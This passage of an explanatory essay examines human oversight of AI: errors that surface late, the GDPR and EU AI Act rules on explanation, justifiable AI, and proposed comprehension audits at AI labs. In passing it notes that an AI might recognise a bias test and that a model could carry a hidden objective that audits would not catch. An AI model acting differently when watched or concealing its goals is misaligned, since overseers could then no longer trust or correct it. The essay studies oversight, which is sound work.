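Delegating the investments is risky because bad choices may look fine for decades. Suppose an office uses AI for 1,000 tasks a year and 2% of the results are wrong. If mistakes show up the next day, the office will probably notice the problem within a few months, after a handful of errors. If each mistake takes five years to show up, the office will have made about 100 of them before it learns of the first. Until then, its records will show no errors, and a competitor that pays people to check everything will look wasteful.

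Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, and companies are automating those tasks first. Meanwhile, senior staff are turning their expertise into training data for the systems that may replace them. Some experimental evidence supports the worry about juniors. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and weren't significantly faster on average.

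Catalini and colleagues propose, among other remedies, making companies liable for the harm their AI systems do, so that skipping the checks is no longer cheap. This should work best where harm appears quickly and somebody can trace it. If the harm takes 30 years to appear, the company may no longer exist to pay for it.

### What European law requires

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people subject to fully automated decisions the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

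In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might satisfy the law by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the information includes trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

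An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is much like Lumbroso's condition. If the agency says she would have passed with two more years at the same address, she can check its record of her addresses, but not whether people who move often are less likely to pay their phone bills.

The EU's AI Act adds two requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop the system. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements,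 if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to have kept its original date. But the postponed provisions include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

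### Explaining a mechanism and justifying a decision

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, argues that computer scientists have been producing the wrong kind of explanation for such laws. A scan of a loan officer's brain as he turns down an application might correctly identify the region that led to the refusal, but this wouldn't help the applicant, who wants to know whether the bank followed the rules. The bank may refuse her because it didn't expect to make a profit on the loan, but not because of her race or for an arbitrary reason.

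Hadfield therefore wants the law to require *justifiable* AI, whose decisions people can defend under a society's rules, rather than merely *explainable* AI. She and her colleagues were exploring the idea of a licence that would let an organisation use an automated system only if its human managers could adequately justify the system's decisions. Gillis and Simons also think the debate about the GDPR should be about justification, with less weight on technical explanations for isolated individuals and more on holding whole systems to account.

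This seems right about what applicants want, but a justification can be false. A bank may sincerely say that it considered only profit while its model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. Somebody has to investigate what caused the decisions to find that out. Hadfield accepts that causes matter when a rule depends on them, and rules against discrimination do. A regulator may need to see the mechanism to test what the bank told an applicant, even if the applicant doesn't need to see it.

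### Can anyone verify an official's reasons?

Defenders of AI often reply that nobody can verify a human official's reasons either, since people often make them up afterwards. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a panel at which the philosopher Boris Babic criticised software that invents explanations for an AI's output after the fact. He gave the example of a court clerk who explains that a judge refused parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

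Courts reviewing an agency's decision often ask whether it is plausible, and don't usually try to verify that it is correct. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American law has increasingly replaced verification with requirements to keep records and give reasons, because generalist judges can't repeat the work of experts.

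Lumbroso gives an example from Virginia of what can go wrong when people don't have to give reasons for their decisions. For some low-risk offenders, judges received a form with a box ticked to recommend an alternative to prison. They could follow or ignore the recommendation without explaining why, so long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave White defendants. Nobody could have seen this gap in a single case, and Lumbroso admits that requiring reasons might not have reduced it, since judges could have written respectable reasons for the same sentences.

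So an official's stated reasons are weaker evidence than they seem. That doesn't justify being equally lenient with an AI's reasons, because people can test an AI in ways they can't test a judge. They can give it the same case a hundred times, changing only the defendant's race. A judge would remember the case and guess the purpose. An AI might also recognise the test, but investigators can repeat it in many forms. Caputo suggests that AI may eventually allow kinds of verification "impossible with human administrators", though he presents this as speculative.

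Reasons are useful even when nobody can prove that they were the real ones. If an office tells a woman that it stopped her benefit because she lives with her brother, she can show that he moved out last year. The office will also find it harder to treat the next applicant differently without saying why. Some decisions need less explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light, for whom a simple description of what happened is enough.

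### Examining the people who approve AI research

Hadfield also co-wrote the proposal for **comprehension audits**, which would test whether people at AI companies understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues worry about AI research in particular, because AI already writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

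Independent auditors based inside the company would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would study it, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The company would propose who attends, but the auditors could insist on others who had played a material part. As in a thesis defence, the auditors would ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail, and how the team responded to surprising results. The team could use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. They would also have to say if they had learned an answer only after the work was finished.

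The standard depends on the subject:

| What the auditors ask about | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity and reasonable care |
| Why the AI model itself behaves as it does | No more than is normal in the industry |

At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would not face discipline, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

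The audits would sample the work, like the tests of track records described earlier. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot with about two audits a week, so 90 would take most of a year. The method is therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single dangerous change that nobody understood. Auditors could improve their chances by choosing suspicious cases.

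A pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting time to train the auditors and give them access. That is little time for a company of this size, but few people outside the companies have the necessary expertise. The auditors might also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access. Teams might cram before the meeting, and companies might weaken the rules when a competitor gets ahead. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving teams short notice, having outsiders supervise the auditors and, eventually, requiring the audits by law. They acknowledge that nobody has tried the audits. A pilot that found no gaps also couldn't show whether the teams understood their work well or the auditors had asked poor questions.

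A team can also understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong, and under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension. The lowest standard applies to the model's own behaviour, which is where a hidden objective would be. That low standard is sensible because everybody would fail a stricter one. But a pass would mean only that people understood how they had built the model, which is much less than understanding the model itself.

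### Labelling findings as verified or understood

An audit can stop a release until somebody understands the work. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, would let people use scientific findings before anyone understands them, as long as researchers label them honestly. They call a finding *verified* if someone has checked it by a method the field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It becomes *understood* when members of the field can also explain it, defend it and contest it. They propose four rules:

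1. A paper that reports a result found by AI says whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. A paper that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of understanding verified findings, and universities give credit for it.
4. That work begins with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should value or pursue.

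Under these rules, doctors could use an AI-designed drug that had succeeded in clinical trials while researchers tried to find out why it worked. Doctors have long used other drugs without knowing the mechanism. The second rule would have applied to the mathematicians who built on OpenAI's quasi-Riemann theorem without examining its proof. Without the label, a reader several papers later might assume that someone had understood the proof.

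Heidari and Mohseni also allow researchers themselves to skip the work of understanding in emergencies, for example when leaving everything to AI would save many lives. They set four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose what they skipped, and the results must get priority for later study. People would still decide which questions to pursue and what the answers mean for them.

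The most serious objection is that money spent on understanding a drug that already works can't go towards finding the next one, and some patients may die as a result. Heidari and Mohseni accept this because they think a society that can't explain what it relies on will be unable to notice or correct its mistakes, and will gradually lose control of its direction. Their argument is more convincing for a drug that millions of people will take for decades than for a minor theorem, which is a good reason for their fourth rule.

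Another objection is that scientists have always had to trust each other. Heidari and Mohseni reply, much as Duede did, that other people can examine a colleague's reasons but may be unable to examine an AI's. They value human understanding for its own sake as well as for catching errors, so they think this difference would matter even if AI systems were more accurate than any scientist.

The labels could be hard to apply. Authors have an incentive to claim to understand their results, and Heidari and Mohseni rely on reviewers and audiences to expose false claims by asking questions. That takes time, and reviewers are already scarce. Understanding also comes in degrees, as it did while number theorists were working through the quasi-Riemann proof, and a single label would hide that. Authors could instead say which steps somebody can explain and defend, and name the person to ask.
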